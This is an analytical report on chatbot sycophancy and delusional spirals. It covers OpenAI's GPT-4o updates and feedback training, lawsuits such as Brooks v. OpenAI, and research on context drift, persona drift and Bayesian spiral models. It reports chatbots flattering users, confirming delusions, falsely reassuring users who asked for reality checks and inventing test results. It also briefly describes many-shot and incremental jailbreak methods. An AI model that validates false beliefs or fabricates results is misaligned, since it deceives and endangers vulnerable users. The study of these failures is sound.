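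*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by ziyunli that extracts more of the article, gives the method's internal name as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

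If this account of LUPO is right, it is stronger evidence than the HH episode that companies put engagement ahead of accuracy. HH was a single release, made in a hurry and reversed in days, whereas LUPO was a training method that engineers kept using because users liked the results, even though it had done little for the model's reasoning. However, the account relies on unnamed people involved in training, and it doesn't show that LUPO made the model less accurate. Companies can reasonably train a chatbot to be pleasant. The staff warnings matter more, but it isn't clear from the extracts what danger the staff had in mind.

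### Earlier warnings about dependence

OpenAI's staff had been arguing about chatbots and vulnerable people since 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app whose users create an artificial friend, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many users fell in love with the friends they created. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Others replied that adults should be able to do what they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

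Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But it gave OpenAI a reason to be wary of treating heavy use as success.

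Krueger's warning shows that people inside OpenAI foresaw that users could become emotionally dependent. These early discussions don't seem to have addressed users who believe they have made a breakthrough, such as reinventing number theory. That is a different problem, even if the same flattery contributes to both.

### From GPT-5 to "code red"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating than GPT-4o and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Many users disliked the change, and some said it felt like losing a friend. In posts quoted by Brooks's lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, Altman wrote that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw older models that people depended on in their work. He also wrote that if a user was fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that".

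In an interview that the lawyers also quote, Altman said that some people felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT, while hundreds of millions of others had only got used to its supportive manner and to the fact that it "would validate certain things". So he knew that validation was part of the product's appeal to ordinary customers too.

In mid-October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities in its first statement about the April update, months before anyone complained that GPT-5 was cold, which counts against critics' reading of the change as a retreat under commercial pressure. But the choice shifts some responsibility to users, who may not know that training a model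 to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

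This is the clearest engagement target anyone has reported at OpenAI. It doesn't strictly contradict the company's August statement that it cares less about time spent, because a target for daily users doesn't measure how long each of them stays. OpenAI could also meet it by attracting new customers or fixing bugs. The diagnosis that reportedly came with the target makes it more troubling. If managers believe that users are leaving because the model validates them less, the obvious way to hit the target is to make it validate them more. The Times's account doesn't show that Turley told anyone to do so.

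On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo that called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. Schechner and colleagues report a more specific instruction from Altman to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits.

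The memo also set a target for a public ranking. Tangermann, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes Altman as wanting OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena", a site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. Researchers at Meta found that those visitors tend to favour the more agreeable answer, so a company that trains its models to win there may make them somewhat more sycophantic, even if they also win by being clearer or more correct.

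Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists ordinary goals alongside personalisation, including speed, reliability and answering a wider range of questions. Altman may also have been right to be confident in the new safeguards. But by December he could not have called any resulting flattery unforeseen, because OpenAI had written in May that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Relying more heavily on such feedback again meant accepting at least some risk.

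OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o until February 2026, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). That was more than nine months after Altman had called its recent updates too sycophantic and three months after Brooks and six others sued. The delay suggests that OpenAI accepted the sycophancy, although it may have kept the model for customers who were fond of it. Some employees had made that argument about Replika in 2020, and it has some force, because plenty of adults liked GPT-4o and came to no harm. It is weaker for people who, like Brooks, kept asking whether the praise was true and got a false answer.

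### What supports OpenAI's account

OpenAI had a written rule against this behaviour before the April update. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, says sycophancy "erodes trust" and rules out flattering users or always agreeing with them, as Fortune reported during the rollback. A company that wanted sycophancy would probably not have published a rule against it. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so in April staff had A/B test results in favour of the update and only their own impressions against it.

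The speed of the withdrawal also counts in the company's favour. OpenAI gave up HH four days after the rollout started, even though that version apparently produced more return visits, which suggests that the company didn't care only about those. Public ridicule surely contributed to the decision. The Times described the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and they can't be typical of the users in the A/B test, who had liked HH.

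In its May post, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour such as sycophancy and deception, even when A/B results look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These commitments address the main problem in April, but they apply to new launches, and GG was already back in service when OpenAI made them.

OpenAI's more general defence is that people return to what they find useful, which is probably true of most users. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement".

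But a few users falling into delusional spirals would barely change the return rate, and the change would look like an improvement. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version of ChatGPT and it draws ten of them into a spiral. If those ten used to open ChatGPT every other day and now open it daily, that adds an average of five visits a day and raises the daily return rate by 0.005 percentage points.

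The same arithmetic counts against the most serious version of the charge, that OpenAI profits from delusion. Ten deluded users add almost nothing to its business, and a "wow" bump in daily users has to come from millions of ordinary people who enjoy the chatbot's manner. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT agreeable, but not to convince anyone that they had broken modern cryptography.

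### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

The insider accounts above are all about OpenAI, so they can't show whether its rivals overruled similar objections. The absence of such reporting about a company isn't evidence that it acted differently.

The companies all face similar competitive pressure. Altman's "code red" was a response to Google, whose Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Any company can also rise in a ranking based on visitors' votes by pleasing the visitors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned in September 2025 that AI built mainly to boost engagement could worsen existing problems with attention and mental health. His warning was sensible, but it isn't evidence of how Google releases its own models.

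A lawsuit against Google makes an allegation similar to the one against OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* covers a suit by the parents of a 13-year-old girl, who say that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders and helped her plan her suicide. They allege that executives knew the December 2025 Gemini model was the most dangerous yet and released it anyway to gain ground on competitors. If they can prove this, it would show that Google accepted a known danger. However, the suit concerns harm to a vulnerable child, so it is little evidence of whether Gemini flatters amateur scientists. Google responded that it has built protections into its AI search features that connect people with real-world support.

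The evidence on Anthropic covers its research but not its release decisions. The company published its own findings of sycophancy in Claude, and it tested for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its launch process. Having a test is better than not having one, but we don't know from this whether a bad result has ever stopped the release of a Claude model. In December 2025, Claude still told some users that their delusions were confirmed.

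### Brooks's lawsuit and OpenAI's defences

Brooks's suit is now part of a larger proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026 so that they could proceed together. His lawyers' case page, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, dates his suit's inclusion to 3 February. Coordination is meant to handle the cases efficiently and is not a ruling on their merits.

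Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features "specifically intended to deepen user dependency and maximize session duration". Their evidence of intention is largely the transcript. They argue that ChatGPT consistently gave replies that prolonged the conversation, especially when Brooks talked about his feelings, and that this reflects a decision to value session length over safety. But a model trained on thumbs-up clicks could produce the same replies without anyone having intended it to prolong conversations. The lawyers will need documents or testimony from inside the company to show intention.

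The lawyers' argument is stronger when they quote OpenAI's own account of the April update, in which the company admitted adding the feedback signal and weakening the one that had restrained sycophancy. They say that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" the training to favour user satisfaction. OpenAI did add the signal on purpose, but it says it did not expect to lose the restraint. The dates also weaken the lawyers' argument, though they reply that the "purported rollback" did not protect Brooks. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates helps them more than the post about HH, because it covers the version that OpenAI restored.

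They also argue that OpenAI could have ended conversations that reinforced a delusion, since ChatGPT already refuses to print a copyrighted book or song lyrics. The comparison is not quite fair, because a filter can recognise a known text, but only someone who understands number theory could see that Brooks's version of it was empty. The flattery was much easier to spot, as Steven Adler later showed with OpenAI's own classifiers. The company's failure to use a tool it already had fits negligence better than a plan to deceive.

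OpenAI's filed answers in other cases are mostly about cause and responsibility. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say ChatGPT encouraged him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that his suicidal thoughts went back years. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Neither answer would easily apply to Brooks, who had no history of mental illness by his own account and was using ChatGPT for the kind of open-ended exploration that OpenAI advertises.

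In October 2026 OpenAI made a broader argument, that a chatbot is not a product at all. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company used it, among other arguments, in asking a federal court to dismiss three Florida suits that blame ChatGPT for its part in a mass shooting at Florida State University. A decision there would not bind the California judge. But if that judge also found that a chatbot is not a product, Brooks would lose his strict product liability claims and have to rely on negligence and California's unfair competition law, regardless of why ChatGPT flattered him.

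In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, in his false belief that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of her complaint. According to the complaint, GPT-4o told him that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry, that replacing him would take a team of nine specialists, and that he was "a level 10 in sanity". She says he then stalked her with the help of psychological reports that ChatGPT wrote about her.

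She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI and warned that ChatGPT was feeding his delusional thinking. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. This would be far more direct acceptance than anything in the Brooks case, because she had warned the company that its chatbot was making a particular man's delusions worse.

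A California judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs and keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued.

In a federal ruling the same month, Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that a suit against OpenAI could continue alongside a similar one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Seeborg did not rule on whether GPT-4o was defective, though the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) could suggest that he had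 found merit in the case.

### The states go to court

In their December 2025 letter to thirteen AI companies, 42 attorneys general asked for changes and warned of existing duties. Some states have since sued, and all the state suits described here are against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these eight states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits amount to one investigation.

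The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also object to a more general claim, that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". This could matter to adults like Brooks, who was in no obvious danger when he started but relied on the chatbot to tell him whether a program worked. The states list encouragement of delusions among the harms, though most of their examples concern violence, suicide and bad medical advice.

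In their complaints, the states cite sycophancy as evidence of motive, arguing that OpenAI used it, along with imitation of human emotion, to manipulate users and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix compare this with the states' earlier claims against social media companies, which led to a settlement with Meta in August 2026. The analogy is imperfect because a social media company chooses what its feed promotes and can directly measure the effect on use, whereas OpenAI's engineers adjusted the weight of a training signal and, according to the company, misjudged the result.

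The states may not need to prove that anyone wanted the model to flatter people, since that will matter less if OpenAI's assurances were false. They also say that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had made the dangers known and that the company kept releasing models without enough testing, which amounts to claiming that it accepted those dangers.

New legislation has been narrower. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in 2026, and the parents suing Google invoke it. But it was written to regulate chatbots that act as friends, and it doesn't obviously cover a man who asks a general-purpose assistant to check his equations.

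Any of these cases could produce better evidence than the press has had. If one reaches discovery, opposing lawyers can request HH's A/B test results, the messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel, and any replies from Altman's lieutenants about the March 2025 emails.

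## How does a single conversation build up to a claim of breakthrough?

Training can make a chatbot tend to agree with users, but it doesn't explain how a question about pi turned, within a week, into a claim to have broken modern encryption. That escalation happened within the conversation. A chatbot generates each reply from the text it has been given, which after the first exchange includes its own earlier replies, rather than reporting a settled opinion of the user's theory.

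### Why praise leads to more praise

Each time a user sends a message, the program gives the language model the entire conversation so far, together with the system prompt and anything retrieved from memory, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the user's messages and r₁, r₂ and so on are the replies, the model draws its reply at turn t from the distribution

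P(r_t | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u_t)

where s is the system prompt and the retrieved memories. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the chat. What changes is the text to the right of the bar, which includes every earlier reply.

Language models pick up patterns from the text they receive, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model that receives three English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate a fourth. Models pick up tone the same way. If a conversation already contains forty excited replies to an amateur's ideas, the next reply is likely to be excited too.

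Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, compare this build-up with jailbreaking, in which people deliberately get round a model's safety training. In one method, the attacker fills the conversation with examples of a model misbehaving, and the model's chance of misbehaving rises predictably with the number of examples. In another, the attacker starts with harmless requests and builds on the model's own replies in small steps. An amateur's conversation about his theory may develop in much the same way, even though he isn't attacking the model.

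The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much earlier text can influence a reply. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Allan Brooks and ChatGPT together wrote about 220 words per exchange, so the original version would have lost the start of their conversation after about 14 exchanges. GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 400 such exchanges if the product used all of it.

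Nicholls and colleagues measured how earlier text affects models' replies by sending them the same messages after conversation histories of different lengths. In September 2025, one of the researchers had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious, and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. The researchers then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by a test message. Coders trained in psychology scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour.

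GPT-4o's average score for risky behaviour, such as accepting Lee's premise or adding to it, rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns of history and 2.12 with all 116. Asked about consciousness, it replied that it had none when given no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it told him "we are on the right track", much as ChatGPT had reassured Brooks.

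GPT-4o did this without much flattery. It averaged only 1.00 for praising the user and was the least warm of the five models. It mostly accepted what Lee said and organised it into something more systematic. A chatbot can therefore lead a user further into a false belief in a fairly neutral tone, which a test that only counts compliments would not detect.

The study has some weaknesses. It used one invented history, about a simulated universe rather than a theorem, and nearly always collected a single reply to each message. The coders did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it, which may have affected their scores. The study tested the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, not the version Brooks used.

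The same history made two of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, more cautious, so a long, delusional conversation doesn't force a model to go along with it. How a model responds depends on how its developer trained it.

### Staying in character

Post-training teaches a model to write the part of a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can write many other parts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, whose missing details the model fills in from its training data. A user can supply some of those details by treating the chatbot as a partner in a historic discovery. In stories about a lone genius, the loyal partner seldom says the discovery is wrong, so a model that continues such a story in character will report progress.

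In *The Assistant Axis*, a project run partly at Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

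They then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

In one example, a user gradually came to believe that he was developing a new theory of AI sentience. The model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, was cautious at first, but its internal activations shifted away from its usual assistant persona as he pressed it. When he mentioned that his family was worried, it replied, "You're touching the edges of something real", and later called him a pioneer. The researchers then replayed his messages while correcting the activations whenever they fell below the level typical of the assistant persona. Qwen then hedged its answers and nudged him towards healthier behaviour.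 This suggests that the internal shift helped cause the validation, though the researchers selected this conversation as an illustration.

The models were mainly responding to the user's latest message, so the drift was less gradual than one might expect. That message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In a long conversation, the models can still end up far from where they began, because the user's messages also change, partly in response to the model's replies. The process can also reverse. After Qwen had played a broker in insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the trials.

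Persona drift doesn't fully explain Brooks's case, because much of his conversation was about formulas and code, and technical questions kept the tested models close to their assistant persona. ChatGPT may have flattered him without leaving that persona, since OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable. The experiment also used fifteen-turn conversations with a simulated user, while Brooks was a real user who talked with ChatGPT for three weeks. None of the three models tested was among the most capable of its time.

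System prompts may also weaken as a chat grows longer. In a 2024 study that *Attractor States* cites, Llama 2 drifted significantly from an assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers attributed the drift to the model paying less attention to the system prompt. If newer models drift in the same way, an instruction to be sceptical of users' theories could have less effect on the hundredth reply than on the first.

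### Carrying the premise into a new chat

A user who begins to doubt a long conversation can open a new one. Unless the program carries memory over between conversations, the new one will contain neither the theory nor the model's earlier praise of it. A program with memory may insert a note before the user's first message, such as "The user is developing a new theory of numbers." Such a note presents the theory as an established fact about the user's life and may well omit that nobody has checked it.

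Nicholls and colleagues point out that conversations used to start from nothing each time but can now continue for weeks or months. They gave the models a full transcript rather than testing memory itself. A transcript is much more detailed than a stored note and probably has a stronger effect. Gemini, which helped Brooks give up his belief, had neither ChatGPT's transcript nor its notes.

Any language model has to use the earlier text of a conversation to answer follow-up questions, but a company can choose whether to add memory across chats.

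### A perfectly logical user

These mechanisms describe the chatbot, but a spiral also needs a user who believes it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sound reasoning would protect one. They modelled a conversation about a question with two possible answers. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but the question could equally be whether a user's theory is a breakthrough. Suppose that it isn't, and that the user starts out undecided, with a probability of one half on each answer. Every round has four steps:

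1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70 percent sure of the breakthrough, there is a 70 percent chance that she says it is real.
2. The bot privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and it may make this up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
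4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

She is naive in one respect, because she assumes that the bot is always impartial. Under that assumption, a report in favour of the breakthrough is 3/5 likely if the breakthrough is real and 2/5 likely if it isn't. The rule for her odds is therefore

new odds = old odds × (3/5)/(2/5) = old odds × 1.5

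A report against the breakthrough divides the odds by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of confirmations and contradictions matters, so a user who started undecided has odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1 after n more confirmations than contradictions. Eleven net confirmations give odds of 86 to 1, or 98.9 percent, and twelve give 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

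An impartial bot very rarely misled the naive user. Even with π at 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot, and at π = 1 half of users ended up certain of the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues explain that a completely sycophantic bot supplies no real information, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she voiced first. This is only roughly right, because in the model a user who first states the false opinion still has about a one in four chance of ending up with the true one.

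In this model, the bot agrees with her in each round, and the repeated agreement makes her falsely certain. The delusion is an unintended side effect, even if a company deliberately made the bot agreeable.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of simple unreliability, the researchers also tested a bot that made up random answers regardless of what the user thought. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, the random bot would mislead just under a quarter of users within 100 rounds, about half as many as the sycophantic bot. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the sycophantic bot's errors follow the user's beliefs and strengthen them.

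The settings are simple enough to show why the users split into two groups. If a user has probability p on the breakthrough, the chance that the next report supports it is πp + (1 − π) × 2/5. This is more than one half when

p > 0.4 + 0.1/π

At π = 0.5, the threshold is 60 percent. On average, users above it move further towards believing in the breakthrough, and users below it move towards the truth. Two chance confirmations raise an undecided user to 69 percent. If π is below 1/6, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the average report always moves users towards the truth, although bad luck can still mislead a few people. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) gives a more elaborate mathematical model, in which the user's own biases and love of flattery also help create two stable states, one of them delusional.

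Starting out sceptical makes a user much less likely to become convinced. A user who starts with odds of 1 to 9,999 that the breakthrough is real needs 35 net confirmations to pass 99 percent, and in this model she will almost never get them. She voices belief in the breakthrough in only about one round in 10,000. In the other rounds she says that it isn't real, and a sycophantic bot agrees, which makes her more sceptical still.

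### Two remedies

Chandra and colleagues first limited the sycophantic bot to true statements, so it could choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report but could not invent any. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π and were significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. The table gives the chance that a naive, undecided user becomes 99 percent sure of the breakthrough, calculated from the same settings with no limit on the number of rounds. Within 100 rounds the chances are somewhat lower, especially for the truthful bot.

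| Sycophancy rate π | Bot that can invent evidence | Bot limited to true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The truthful bot does this well partly because it has only two facts to choose from. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64 percent of the time. With ten facts, the figure would be 99.4 percent, and the truthful bot would be almost as misleading as one that lies. Real chatbots can usually find far more than two facts. A sycophantic chatbot asked about the formula n² + n + 41 could truthfully list 40 values of n that give a prime number without mentioning that the next value doesn't.

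The other remedy was to warn the user. She now knew how the bot chose its reports, but not how often it was being sycophantic (π). She began by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updated her beliefs about π and the breakthrough together. Spirals became much rarer at every value of π, though they were still significantly above the baseline from 0.1 to 0.5. They declined from about 0.6, because a bot that agrees nearly all the time is easy to spot. A warned user then discounts what it says and remains undecided.

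With both remedies together, spirals were again rarer than for naive users, but they rose with π and were significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful bot misled warned users more than the bot that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones. They compare this with an economics result in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can win more convictions, even from a judge who knows the strategy.

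The paper's title is somewhat misleading, because "ideal Bayesians" covers two very different users. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false belief that the bot is impartial. The warned user has no such false belief, and in the model, her full understanding of the bot removes most of the danger by limiting how often she can go wrong. To be 99 percent sure of the breakthrough after starting undecided, she needs evidence at least 99 times as likely to appear if the breakthrough is real as if it isn't. Such evidence can therefore appear in at most one in 99 of the conversations where the breakthrough isn't real, averaged over the sycophancy rates she initially considered.

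Few real users have that understanding. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

### Testing the model against Brooks

The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result, since the paper reports simulations of one simplified model. The article itself says that real users are likely to behave very differently and that nobody knows how often such spirals occur. The model shows that flattery could produce false certainty even when a user reasons correctly, but several of its assumptions don't fit what happened to Brooks.

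The most serious mismatch is in how the bot responds to doubt. In the model, a sycophantic bot agrees with the user's latest statement, so a user who asks whether she is deluded would be told that she is. ChatGPT instead reassured Brooks whenever he asked for a reality check, supporting the story they had built together even when his latest message questioned it. A bot that always defends the theory would give a naive sceptic her 35 confirmations in 35 replies. GPT-4o's reply to Lee's doubts, after 116 turns of the same delusion, suggests that a long conversation history can produce this behaviour.

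The model also gives every report the same weight, but Brooks received what looked like test results. A language model can write "the decryption succeeded" without running any program, and in a conversation about a breakthrough, that sentence fits better than an admission of failure. Later replies then depend on text that includes the sentence, so the chatbot may treat it as established and build further claims on it.

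Suppose a user thinks that a real breakthrough would certainly pass a test and that a false one would pass only 1 percent of the time. A reported pass then multiplies the odds he gives his theory by 100, as much as eleven or twelve confirmations do in the model of Chandra and colleagues. Three invented passes would raise his confidence from 1 in 10,000 to just over 99 percent. They should not change his mind, because the chatbot would have reported success whether or not the theory was true. This may help explain how someone who keeps asking sceptical questions can still become convinced.

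Another assumption is that each round brings independent evidence. Replies in a real conversation depend on one another, and twelve of them may restate a single judgement in different words. A user who then counts them as twelve pieces of evidence moves from even odds to 99.2 percent, when he should count them as one and reach only 60 percent.

Bayes' rule also works only for claims that make predictions. Chandra and colleagues can specify how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer, but nobody could do that for a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Such a theory can survive any disappointing result because its author and the chatbot can always reinterpret it. Lee's delusion survived in much the same way when his attempt to manipulate reality failed.

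The user in the model has no friends, books or experts to consult. A trusted expert whose verdict divided her odds by 100 would lower her confidence from 99.2 percent to about 56 percent. Adding such people to the model would make spirals rarer, at least for users who listen to them. Brooks wrote to experts, but hardly any replied.

Finally, the researchers set π by assumption and kept it constant. They cite tests in which several leading models gave sycophantic answers 50 to 70 percent of the time, but they offer this range only as a rough guide, and it doesn't show how often ChatGPT praised amateur theories. Results from Nicholls and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rate would rise during a deluded conversation, making late replies more misleading than early ones. The rate would fall for a model that became more cautious as the history grew.

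### What psychiatrists add

Chandra and colleagues deliberately gave their user no psychological weaknesses, but Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, argue that human biases are an essential part of the process, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. The user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes surer and says so, and the stronger statement shapes the next reply. Confirmation bias leads the user to give more weight to supporting evidence, and a user who sees the chatbot as an understanding companion may be slower to doubt it.

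A small change to the Bayesian model shows how much confirmation bias could matter. Suppose a user who already favours the breakthrough divides its odds by only 1.2 after each contradiction but still multiplies them by 1.5 after each confirmation. Even an impartial bot, whose reports favour the truth 60 percent of the time, would on average push him towards the false belief. Some people could therefore spiral without any flattery, and flattery would make the problem worse.

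To demonstrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user had a set level of paranoia and believed that colleagues had deliberately left him out of a team lunch. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Greater paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted greater paranoia in the user's next one (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia also predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

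A spiral takes more than influence in both directions. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so an increase that passes once around the loop returns at about a sixth of its original size. For paranoia to keep rising, much of the paranoia each side has already expressed must also persist. The researchers assigned the chatbot a personality in each conversation, and some of these personalities reinforced paranoia. They acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

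*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes a related hypothesis, the "amplification spiral", which combines sycophancy with two other tendencies. One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. In a study the paper cites of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users adjusted their language more gradually. An amateur who uses "dimension" loosely may therefore see the chatbot repeat the word in fluent scientific prose and mistake this imitation for expert agreement.

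The other tendency is hyperpersonalised generation, which means producing new content from the user's own ideas and history. A personalised reply goes beyond sycophantic agreement by extending the user's theory, connecting it to things he has mentioned and giving him more to work on. The review's example is Stein-Erik Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. A chatbot can keep doing this indefinitely, whereas a friend would get tired or annoyed.

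This is closer to Brooks's experience than simple agreement is. ChatGPT named his theory, proposed uses for it and wrote programs for it. Chandra and colleagues' bot can only report evidence on a question the user has already posed, so their model doesn't show how a chatbot turns a vague remark into a theory.

The three tendencies are hard to tell apart in practice. Moore and colleagues counted the rephrasing of users' messages in the logs they studied as sycophancy, but Augustin and colleagues suggest it could support linguistic alignment. Augustin and colleagues also say that their framework is a hypothesis, and that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. Nobody has yet varied the three tendencies separately to see which changes people's beliefs.

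Psychiatrists also disagree about the comparison with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the traditional diagnosis requires a partner who is genuinely psychotic, which a chatbot isn't, and that diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder. Augustin and colleagues keep the comparison only as a metaphor. In their view, a chatbot helps the user construct a delusion rather than passing on a finished one.

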